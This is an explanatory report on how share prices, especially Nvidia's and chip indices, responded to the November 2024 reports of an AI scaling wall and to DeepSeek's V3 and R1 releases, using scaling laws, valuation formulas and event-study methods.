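# How financial markets read the AI scaling-wall debate and the DeepSeek selloff

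## How can a share price contain a forecast about AI scaling?

The AI scaling debate is about whether language models will keep improving enough to justify the cost as developers train them with more computing power. Researchers started the debate, and investors joined it because a few listed companies have committed very large sums in the expectation that they will. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, at about $765 billion for 2026.

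Two events brought the dispute over scaling into the stock market. In November 2024, journalists reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. In January 2025, a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, set off a record one-day loss of market value at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A share price is a valuation of future profits, and investors' views about scaling are only one of the things that affect it. Inferring those views from a price change requires some knowledge of how developers train models and how investors value companies.

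### What more computing power buys

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Researchers track progress by measuring the model's prediction error on text it was not trained on. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it also uses chips and electricity.

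A scaling law is a fitted formula for how that error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that the error fell along a smooth curve. For computing power the formula was

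L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the error, C is the computing power that goes into training and C₀ is a constant from the fit. The formula assumes that the developer divides the computing power well between a bigger model and more text. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes off 11% of what remains. Halving the error would take roughly a million times the computing power.

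Diminishing returns are therefore part of a power law from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each doubling of model size or data also lowers the error by only a few percent. A new model that costs far more and improves only a little is consistent with the law. Signs of a real wall would include error falling more slowly than the curve predicts, or lower error no longer leading to useful abilities. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the error reaches zero. Other researchers have fitted different exponents, so the 2020 figure is a historical example rather than a fixed constant.

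Reports in late 2024 claimed that AI scaling was approaching something like a wall. Keegan summed up the worry that November in *Nvidia thinks it has a way to grind plateaus into vertical scale*, writing that adding more data and chips might be reaching its limits and that the steady gains might be levelling off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied on an earnings call that pretraining still scaled but was no longer enough. He pointed to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more computing power per answer. Huang had an obvious interest in this reply because he sells the chips, but the logic holds. If developers can get better answers with more inference, a wall in pretraining need not reduce the demand for chips.

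### Two kinds of return

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "returns" to mean two different things. Technical returns to scale are the gain in model capability from a given increase in computing power, while economic returns to scale are the extra profit from a given increase in spending on computing power.

Technical progress in AI and developers' profits can move in opposite directions. For example, one model might complete 90% of a firm's invoices correctly, and a successor, trained at ten times the cost, might complete 99%. A clerk would have to check every invoice from the first model but perhaps only a sample from the second, so a modest technical gain would produce a large economic one. But if three rival developers reached 99% in the same month and undercut one another until the firm paid almost nothing for the service, the same technical gain would benefit the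 customer and leave the developers with no profit from it.

Shareholders own claims on profits, so the technical returns to scaling matter to them only through their effect on those profits. Wang and Chen write that this effect depends on depreciation, energy costs, competition and how quickly customers adopt the product. They cite the dot-com boom, when the internet worked as promised but many internet companies were still worth far less than investors had paid for them.

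### From a belief to a price

Suppose an investor thinks the next tenfold increase in computing power will bring little that customers want. The investor then expects AI developers to plan fewer giant training runs. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, would have less reason to build and would cut their capex. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips and, with more suppliers competing for each order, might earn less on each one. The investor therefore lowers their forecast of chipmakers' profits for every future year and offers less for the shares.

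An investor can be right about the technology and still misjudge the share, because any step in the reasoning that connects them can fail. If scaling slowed, developers might move their chips from training to inference, or a hyperscaler might keep building because it fears that a rival will.

The last step, from future profits to a price today, has a standard formula:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

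D₁ is the cash investors expect the share to pay them next year, D₂ the cash in the year after, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of future cash. It combines the interest rate on safe assets with an extra return for bearing risk. If the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to D₁/(r − g), known as the Gordon formula.

A hypothetical chipmaker can illustrate why a fall in share price is hard to interpret. The company pays all its profit to shareholders, and nobody expects it to grow.

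| What changes | Chips sold per year | Profit per chip | Discount rate | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | $15,000 | 10% | $150 billion |
| Lower volume | 800,000 | $15,000 | 10% | $120 billion |
| Lower margin | 1,000,000 | $12,000 | 10% | $120 billion |
| Higher discount rate | 1,000,000 | $15,000 | 12.5% | $120 billion |

The shares fall by 20% in all three cases. Only lower sales volume directly reflects demand for computing power, and even there the cause is unclear. Buyers may want fewer chips because scale has stopped improving models, or because engineers have learned to get the same capability from less hardware. The second cause would be a technical advance that is bad news only for hardware sellers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, takes the second view of the January 2025 selloff, arguing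 that investors had received news about AI's production function, meaning the amount of computing power that a given capability requires.

Expected growth makes a share price even more sensitive to forecasts. A company whose profit will be $9 billion next year and then grow by 4% a year for ever is also worth $150 billion at a 10% discount rate. If expected growth falls to 2.5%, the value drops to $120 billion, even though next year's profit is unchanged. Prices also depend on profits far in the future. Even for the chipmaker with no growth, about 62% of the starting value comes from profits more than five years away, well beyond the period any order book covers.

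### Measuring the reaction to news

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Economists deal with this by means of an event study, which compares the move around a piece of news with the move they would have expected without it. In the procedure that MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out, the researcher first chooses an event window, often the day of the news and the day after. Data from an earlier period, for instance the preceding 120 days, then show how the share usually moves with the market:

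normal return = α + β × market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Say a chipmaker's share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, so it tends to move one and a half times as far as the market. If the market falls 2% in a day, the share's normal return is −3%. If the share falls 10% that day, its abnormal return is −7%.

This method works best for news about one ordinary company. By November 2024 Nvidia had become the most valuable company in the United States, so bad news about AI chips also pulls down the market index, and a researcher who subtracts the market's fall also subtracts part of the effect. The choice of window matters too, since investors may take days to notice or understand a development, and other news can move prices in the meantime. Taboga compares prices around two Chinese model releases, in January 2025 and July 2026. Both windows fell in earnings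 season, and the second also overlapped with a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, so Taboga reports plain returns and does not present them as effects of the releases.

Researchers usually reduce noise in share prices by averaging over many similar events, so that unrelated movements on any single day largely cancel out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of 88 US companies that announced their first dividends. On average, their shares rose by about 5% around the announcement and showed no significant abnormal return afterwards. The scaling debate has produced only a handful of events of comparable weight, and each brought different news.

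Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, come closest to a repeated test. They measured how strongly each company's shares move with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Over the five days around the release of new models from the leading developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the gap to 0.9%, and the statistical evidence for that smaller gap was weak. A gap of about 0.34% a week remained when they excluded release weeks, so investors were not learning about AI only when new models came out. The study also measures exposure to AI use, which can grow rapidly whether or not bigger training runs are worthwhile.

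### The joint-hypothesis problem

Every calculation of this kind assumes a model of how investors set prices. The economist Eugene Fama made this point in 1970, and it is now called the joint-hypothesis problem. To test whether prices reflect the available information, a researcher needs a theory of the return that investors require. A failed test could therefore mean that prices don't reflect the information or that the theory is wrong.

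The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers the problem negligible over a single day. That is surely right for the normal return, since a required return of 10% a year comes to about 0.04% per trading day. But it doesn't apply to news that changes the required return itself. Campbell (2014) explains in *Empirical Asset Pricing* that the price reaction measures a change in a company's fundamental value only if the event doesn't change the riskiness of its shares. News that upsets everyone's assumptions about AI could easily change that risk. Investors may expect the same average profits from a chipmaker as before, but pay less for its shares because they are much less sure of those profits.

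There is good evidence that the discount rate, or something that behaves like it, moves a great deal. Robert Shiller showed in 1981 that US share prices had swung far more than later dividends could justify at a constant discount rate. Fama and Shiller accept the same facts but disagree about whether shifting attitudes to risk or misjudgement explains them. Campbell shows that nobody can settle this from prices alone, because any set of prices that fits rational, cautious investors also fits investors who ignore risk and hold distorted beliefs. Settling it requires other evidence, such as surveys of what investors expect. Wang and Chen describe the same problem for AI. If an AI share looks too expensive, investors may have overpaid, or the analyst's model may have left out growth that investors correctly foresee.

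The change in a giant company's market value is a poor measure of how much one piece of news was worth, as company takeovers show. Ben-David's *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* summarises a study of more than 47,000 acquisition announcements between 1980 and 2018, in which the buyer's abnormal return bore essentially no relation to how the deal turned out. When Microsoft bought CyberX for $160 million, its shares rose by 2.25%, adding about $33.5 billion to its market value. That is too much to attribute to the deal; investors were revising their view of Microsoft as a whole. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a buyer chooses when to make a deal and thereby reveals something about itself, while Nvidia had no say in when DeepSeek published a model, but the same caution applies to Nvidia's loss.

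### Which prices to watch

Analysts cannot distinguish the effects of volume, margins and discount rates by looking at a single share price. Comparing several prices tells them more, because different beliefs about AI should move different securities in different directions. The table shows the price moves one would expect if investors changed their minds only about the technology.

| Security | If further scale stops paying | If the same capability becomes much cheaper |
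|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Fall | Fall, unless cheaper AI raises use by more than enough to compensate |
| Power companies | Fall, as data centres need less electricity | Same as chipmakers |
| Hyperscalers | Unclear: slower growth, but less to spend | Unclear: lower costs, but more competitors |
| Software firms | Unclear: fewer new features to sell, but less danger that AI replaces their products | Mostly rise, as an input gets cheaper |
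| Government bonds | Yields fall if investors expect slower economic growth | Yields rise if investors expect faster growth |

Chipmakers' share prices give the strongest signal, since little besides AI demand drives their sales. Wang and Chen report that data centres supplied $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. These share prices are also the hardest to interpret, because either belief can lower them. Software firms' share prices help to show which belief is responsible. Bond prices reflect the whole economy, but on most days inflation and central banks affect them far more than anything an AI developer does.

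The companies at the centre of the dispute had no daily share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2024 and 2025, so outsiders learned what investors thought they were worth only from occasional funding rounds. DeepSeek was affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund. By July 2026 traders could buy futures on OpenAI and Anthropic on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga uses these futures but cautions that thin trading may limit how informative they are. The share prices of listed investors are an indirect guide. Amazon has invested in both companies, Alphabet in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. But these investors have much larger businesses of their own, and Microsoft's share price moves with its office software and cloud contracts as well as with OpenAI's prospects.

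## How did investors react to the reports of a scaling wall in November 2024?

Nvidia's shares closed at about $147.60 on 8 November 2024 and at $147.01 on 19 November. Between those dates, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less from their newest models than they had hoped. Chip shares as a group did worse than Nvidia, though there were other reasons for them to fall. The hyperscalers' shares moved in different directions.

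### Three reports in five days

On Saturday 9 November The Information, a technology news site, published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), OpenAI employees who tested the company's next large model, code-named Orion, found it better than existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In coding, Orion might not be reliably better than earlier models. The Information's follow-up, Victor's *Following OpenAI, Google Changes Tack to Overcome AI Slowdown*, reported that Google was struggling to improve its Gemini models as fast as it had the year before.

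Reuters published the next report before US markets opened on Monday 11 November. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early advocate of scale, as saying that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Much of the article was about reasoning models as a way around the problem. OpenAI already had o1, and researchers at Anthropic, Google and xAI were developing their own versions.

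On Wednesday 13 November, Bloomberg published *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Its reporters wrote that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. They also wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost, and that its release had been delayed.

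The Reuters and Bloomberg reporters relied heavily on unnamed people close to the companies, and neither article gave figures for prediction error. They described results that fell short of developers' hopes, so investors could not tell from the articles whether error had stopped following the scaling law. Bloomberg's reporters also wrote that modest improvements might not justify the cost of building and running new models, which matters more to shareholders.

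### Share prices during the reports

The table below gives daily changes in Nvidia's share price and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, a standard index of chip companies. The index figures come from closing levels in YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)* (2024). The Nvidia figures come from Briefing.com's daily *Stock Market Update* (2024) and Fidelity's *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)* (2024).

| Trading day | News about scaling | Other news | Nvidia | Chip index |
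|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 11 Nov | The Information (Saturday), Reuters | US curbs on AI chip exports to China | −1.6% | −2.5% |
| Tue 12 and Wed 13 Nov | Bloomberg (Wednesday) | US inflation figures (Wednesday) | +0.7% | −2.9% |
| Thu 14 Nov | | | +0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fri 15 Nov | | Weak forecast from Applied Materials, interest-rate worries | −3.3% | −3.4% |
| Mon 18 Nov | | Reports that Nvidia's new chips overheat | −1.3% | +1.1% |
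| Tue 19 Nov | | | +4.9% | +0.6% |
| Wed 20 Nov | | Nvidia's results, after the close | −0.8% | −0.7% |
| Thu 21 Nov | Huang's answer on the evening call | First trading day after the results | +0.5% | +1.6% |

Monday 11 November is the best day for an event study, because two of the reports came out between Friday's close and Monday's opening. The S&P 500 rose 0.1% that day, so the broader market doesn't explain Nvidia's 1.6% fall. But Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2024) attributed the fall to the US government's request that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, stop exporting AI chips to China.

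Two days later, when the Bloomberg report appeared, the chip index fell 2.0%. That evening's *Stock Market Update* covered the new inflation figures at length but gave no reason for the fall in chip shares. Microsoft rose 0.5%. During the day's trading, Amazon was up 1.6% and Alphabet down 1.1%, according to MNI's *US STOCKS*. These moves show no obvious pattern. Alphabet owns one of the disappointing models, but Microsoft and Amazon had invested in the developers of the other two, and their shares rose. It is also unclear what a scaling wall would mean for hyperscalers' shares.

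None of these daily moves was unusual. Over the 14 trading days before the first report, the chip index's daily changes had a standard deviation of about 2.1%, and the index fell 4.0% on 31 October. Options traders expected even larger swings in Nvidia. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2024) gives an implied volatility (the size of future price swings, inferred from option prices) of 74% a year on 14 November, or about 4.7% a day. That figure was inflated by Nvidia's approaching results. Excluding the move traders expected on results day, it falls to roughly 3% to 4% for an ordinary day.

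From 8 to 15 November the chip index lost 8.6%, almost twice the standard deviation expected over five days. The loss seems to reflect problems in the chip industry more than doubts about scaling. Nvidia, which depended more on giant training runs than most companies in the index, lost only 3.8%. More than a third of the index's loss came on the Friday, after Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, issued a forecast that disappointed investors.

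The US presidential election on 5 November also makes the market's reaction harder to interpret. The chip index rose 3.1% the day after the vote and 2.3% the next day, and Nvidia set a record close of $148.88 on 7 November. Investors were buying whatever they thought would do well under Donald Trump, but Choe (2024) reported in *Stock market today* that this enthusiasm was cooling by 12 November. By 13 November, the chip index had lost all its gains from those two days. Some investors were probably just taking profits from the post-election rally.

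Prices this noisy also limit what anyone can detect. Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and its shares routinely moved 3% to 4% a day, which changed its market value by more than $100 billion. A one-day loss would have to be about twice that large for a researcher to confidently separate it from noise. The reports could therefore have taken $100 billion off Nvidia's value undetected. The prices rule out a panic, but they don't show that investors ignored the news.

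### Nvidia's results of 20 November

Investors expected to learn more when Nvidia reported its quarterly results. Hetzner (2024), in *Jensen Huang must answer 3 main questions when Nvidia reports earnings*, put a plateau in AI progress first among the worries, ahead of overheating chips and the accounting troubles of Super Micro, a server maker and large Nvidia customer. Hetzner reasoned that Nvidia's customers would order more cautiously if they came to believe in diminishing returns.

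Nvidia's revenue rose 94% from a year earlier to $35.1 billion, McKenna (2024) reported in *Wall Street avoids Nvidia selloff after blowout earnings call*. Data centres accounted for $30.8 billion of it, and profit more than doubled to $19.3 billion. Options prices had implied a move of almost 8% in either direction, or roughly $300 billion of market value, but the shares fell by less than 2% in after-hours trading. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Weakens in Late Trading After Nvidia Earnings* (2024) attributed the fall to a disappointing revenue forecast, although the $37.5 billion forecast was slightly above the analysts' consensus. The shares closed up 0.5% the next day.

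The first question on the call was whether progress in language models had stalled. Huang replied that developers could now scale pretraining, inference and post-training, in which they improve a pretrained model with feedback from people or other models. *Nvidia CEO waves off Blackwell production concerns* (McKenna, 2024) reports that Huang also said the largest recent models had needed at most 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, while the next generation would start at 100,000 of the more powerful Blackwells.

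The results were weak evidence, though, about whether scaling had hit a wall. The quarter had ended in late October, before any of the three reports. Nvidia also could not make chips fast enough to fill its orders, so demand could fall without reducing sales. If customers want 130 chips and the factory can make 100, a drop in demand to 110 leaves revenue unchanged. Strong sales therefore showed that demand exceeded supply, but not by how much or how long that would last. What Huang said about customers' plans was more relevant, although he had an interest in presenting demand as strong.

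The calm ended when Nvidia fell 3.2% on Friday 22 November. It was down another 3.2% by midday on Monday, while other chip shares rose. The *Stock Market Update* for that Monday attributed the second fall to profit-taking. Some investors may have taken longer to react to the call, but nothing in the prices shows that concerns about scaling caused either fall.

### What analysts and fund managers wrote

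On the afternoon before Nvidia's results, 68 of the 76 analysts in a Bloomberg survey rated the stock a buy. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, one of the best-known technology bulls, expected Nvidia's customers to spend $1 trillion or more and wrote after the earnings call that the company would "continue to underpromise and overdeliver".

Other analysts wrote about orders. Bisnow's *Nvidia Doubles Data Center Sales As CEO Dismisses Fears Of 'AI Wall'* quotes notes from several firms. Goldman Sachs saw growing demand "across all customer groups", and Jefferies thought Nvidia's momentum would accelerate. Brian Colello of Morningstar wrote that supply was holding back data-centre revenue, which would rise as Nvidia made more chips. These arguments are about the next few quarters and could all be right even if pretraining had hit a wall.

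Investors in private AI companies discussed the technology more directly. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, told Hu and Tong that the industry would move from "massive pre-training clusters toward inference clouds", meaning servers in many places that run finished models. If so, demand for computing power would continue but move to a different part of the market.

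The most detailed bearish case came from an investor newsletter, UncoverAlpha's *Nvidia's earnings and the LLM scaling laws slowdown?*. Its author noticed that Huang, when asked about pretraining, quickly turned to the other two kinds of scaling, and took this as a hint that pretraining was slowing. The author worried that Nvidia's profit per chip would fall, but did not expect chip demand to collapse. Nvidia had no serious competitor in chips for pretraining, but inference is simpler work that rival chips can also do, and customers who run models all day care more about price. Nvidia was keeping about 55% of its revenue as net profit, and the author called keeping that margin the company's biggest challenge. This is the "lower margin" case of the hypothetical chipmaker in the previous section.

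Mark Yusko, who ran the investment firm Morgan Creek Capital, was blunter about Nvidia. "I would be a seller," he told CNBC in the week of the reports. Hetzner attributes this to Yusko's concerns about Super Micro rather than the scaling wall. Yusko feared that Nvidia might lose a major customer, and he compared the situation with Nortel and Cisco, the network equipment makers that crashed in 2000 and 2001.

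### Why was the response so small?

Investors may have disbelieved the reports. The sources were mostly anonymous, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that week that he would bet on scaling to continue, though he was not certain. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, thought the wall was probably a temporary plateau, though he found it striking that all the leading developers had hit it at once. But analysts opened the call with the subject, which they would be less likely to do if investors had dismissed the reports outright. A survey of fund managers before and after 9 November would show how many changed their minds. Without one, the release of Orion could help show whether investors had believed the reports. If it disappointed users, investors who had dismissed the reports would have to value chip shares lower, while those who had believed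 them and seen no threat to profits would not.

Investors may also have already priced in the news. Siegler wrote that rumours had been building for months, and by October outsiders had noticed that Anthropic had removed the promise of a new Opus from parts of its website. Analysts also expected Nvidia's growth to slow. UncoverAlpha puts their forecasts of revenue growth at 48.5% for the following year and 20% for the year after. Nvidia's record close two days before the first report doesn't rule this explanation out, because the shares could have been even higher without the rumours. A better test would be to date the earlier hints and check whether chip shares fell as each one appeared.

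Perhaps investors expected reasoning models to replace whatever demand pretraining lost. The Reuters article included this argument alongside the bad news, before Huang made it. But Hu and Tong also warned that Nvidia could face more competition in inference. An investor who accepted the whole argument should have preferred Nvidia's rivals to Nvidia, but other chip shares fell further than Nvidia's that week. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because the rivals had other troubles, including job cuts at AMD. The day OpenAI released its preview of o1 would provide a cleaner test. If investors thought reasoning would create demand for chips, chipmakers should have gained on that news, and those strongest in inference should have gained most.

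The most directly supported explanation is that investors were looking at near-term orders. Analysts wrote about little else, and the cloud companies that accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had already raised their capital spending plans for the following year. Commentators explaining falls in chip shares that fortnight pointed to things that affect sales soon, such as export curbs, a supplier's forecast and overheating chips. This focus need not be short-sighted, since this year's orders may be the best available clue to profits many years away.

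Analysts' forecasts for different years could help to test whether investors absorbed the reports or cared only about orders. If they absorbed the reports, forecasts of Nvidia's revenue several years ahead should have fallen while those for the next year held steady. If they cared only about orders, both should have held steady until a hyperscaler cut its spending plans. No hyperscaler had made such a cut before the far larger selloff that followed DeepSeek's release two months later, so investors cannot have been watching only orders.

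## What was the news in DeepSeek's models, and why did prices move a week late?

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns, released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3 further. Both are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. Nvidia's shares rose in the week of R1's release and fell 17% on Monday 27 January.

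This delay makes it harder to explain the selloff as a response to technical news. The $5.6 million training cost that alarmed investors had been in V3's technical report since 26 December, according to MarketWatch's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. The timeline below also draws on Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025) and Mercer, Spillard and Martin's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

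| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thu 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3's technical report, with the cost figure |
| Fri 10 Jan 2025 | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentions DeepSeek on Joe Rogan's podcast |
| Mon 20 Jan | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US market holiday |
| Sat 25 Jan | An essay against Nvidia's shares spreads online; Hong Kong researchers reproduce part of R1's method |
| Sun 26 Jan | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store |
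| Mon 27 Jan | The selloff |
| Tue 28 Jan | US Google searches for "DeepSeek" peak |

### What DeepSeek built

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The amount of computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3. Yet V3 beat it on key benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article in a specialist newsletter.

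The design did not surprise researchers. Mercer and colleagues trace it to a 2020 Google translation model, and DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024.

R1 added reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers explain the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They gave V3 problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 answers to each. A simple program marked the answers, and the training then made the better ones more likely. Each answer's score depended on how it compared with the other 15:

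score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point, each right answer scores about +1.7 relative to the group and each wrong one about −0.6. Because DeepSeek compared answers within the group, it didn't have to train a second model to estimate how well the first should be doing.

An experimental version, R1-Zero, raised its score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% in this way. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the researchers added worked examples and more training to produce R1. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Like o1, it used hundreds or thousands of tokens to reason before answering, so it could still be expensive to run even though its training was cheap.

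### What the cost figures covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the computing for the training run would have cost $5.576 million to rent, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. With about 2,000 of them, the run would have taken a little under two months.

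R1's own training cost much less. DeepSeek's researchers put it at $294,000, again at $2 an hour:

- $202,000 for R1-Zero
- $10,000 for creating training examples
- $82,000 for R1 itself

DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model, using older chips, and the total excludes that work. The figures for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million.

Investors did not have the R1 figure in January. DeepSeek released it that September with the peer-reviewed version of the paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* calls it the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. People who said in January that R1 had cost $6 million were quoting the cost of V3.

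For comparison, Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index that the computing used for training cost about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is about one-fourteenth of the GPT-4 estimate and one-thirtieth of the Llama estimate. Llama is the fairer comparison, because OpenAI released GPT-4 almost two years before V3, and developers had since gained better chips and methods.

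DeepSeek also charged far less than OpenAI. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens through DeepSeek's API, the service that lets other companies' software use a model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Input tokens cost $0.55 per million for R1 and $15 for o1-preview. R1 was even cheaper than models that did not reason at length, such as GPT-4o, which cost $10 per million output tokens.

A low price does not prove a low cost, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers. But R1's weights were public, so any company with enough chips could run the model and measure the cost of serving it. Outsiders could check that cost much more easily than the cost of training. The price per token is still an imperfect guide to the cost of an answer, because reasoning models differ in how many tokens they use.

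### The dispute over the $5.6 million

Critics said that the $5.6 million left out most of the cost of developing a model. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, buying and labelling data, failed training runs and other research. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, in Interconnects, makes a similar objection. But the fault was mostly in how others used the figure, since DeepSeek had itself said it was incomplete, as Lambert acknowledged in a correction.

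Many people compared V3's reported computing cost with much larger sums quoted by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* objects that neither had explained what those sums covered. They could have covered one training run, since 30,000 chips at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million, or they could have included staff, data and failed experiments. The article also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that research staff may account for 30% to 50% of total training costs. If computing made up all the rest, V3 would have cost about $8 million to $11 million with staff included. Salaries alone therefore cannot explain why the figure is so far below $100 million. The reported cost probably leaves out a larger expense, the experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to train V3.

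The cost of those experiments depends on how many chips DeepSeek had. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company acknowledged having 10,000 older A100 chips, bought before the US restricted their sale. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in the week before the selloff that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 of the more powerful H100s, but he gave no public evidence. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 50,000 chips for a year would cost about $876 million, more than 150 times the reported cost of V3's training run.

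Both numbers can be true, because a company with 50,000 chips can use 2,000 for one run and the rest for research or for serving customers. But they lead to very different conclusions about Nvidia's value. If a developer needs thousands of chips to discover an efficient method, efficient models threaten chip sales less than the $5.6 million figure suggests. Kahn similarly writes that if Wang was right, Nvidia might be in a better position than the panic implied.

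OpenAI raised another possible omission on 29 January, two days after the selloff, suggesting that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", meaning trained on their outputs. If so, V3's or R1's low cost would partly depend on OpenAI's earlier spending, and the figure would show only the cost of following a leading developer. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers later told the journal *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that V3's training text came from the web and so would have included some AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications had shown it was probably unnecessary.

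The narrower claim, about the cost of the training run itself, has held up well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula for training costs to V3's size and the 14.8 trillion tokens of its training text. The formula predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing. The calculation shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't fully verify them, because outsiders can count a public model's parameters but can't check how much text it was trained on.

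The same calculation shows that V3 was consistent with the scaling laws. DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to reach a given capability, and its results did not imply that more computing power would stop improving models.

### Why investors waited

In an efficient market, investors act quickly on public information. An event study of R1 that used only the first two trading days after its release would have missed the selloff. Researchers have therefore had to choose windows that include the later fall. Zhao uses 21 to 28 January, and Taboga uses 24 to 27 January. Taboga calls the reaction delayed and says it came after the first adoption data and outside analyses had circulated.

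The delay was shorter if R1 was the real news. In December, DeepSeek had shown that it could cheaply train a good general-purpose model. But reasoning models were then the industry's main answer to the scaling wall, and investors could still believe that only the richest American developers could build the best ones. R1 made this much harder to believe, and it made the December cost figure more significant. Prices moved only four trading days after R1's release. Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, was announced on one of those days, which gave investors a reason to buy chip shares.

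Investors may have spent those four days waiting for others to test the model, which was sensible because a little-known company had made a surprising claim about itself. On 25 January, just before the selloff, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported applying a similar method to a model with only 7 billion parameters. Using 8,000 practice problems, they raised its score on the mathematics competition from 16.7% to 33.3%. This supported DeepSeek's account of how it had trained R1, but it couldn't confirm what V3 had cost.

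Waiting for DeepSeek's claims to be checked can explain why investors did not sell on 21 January, but it is a poor explanation of why so many sold on Monday the 27th. By then they still had no independent confirmation of the $5.6 million, and Wang had publicly cast doubt on DeepSeek's account of its chips. Even basic facts about the model were confused. Kahn wrote that day that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, which was true only of much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Zhao cites estimates of $100,000 to $120,000 for the chips needed to run a compressed version of the full model.

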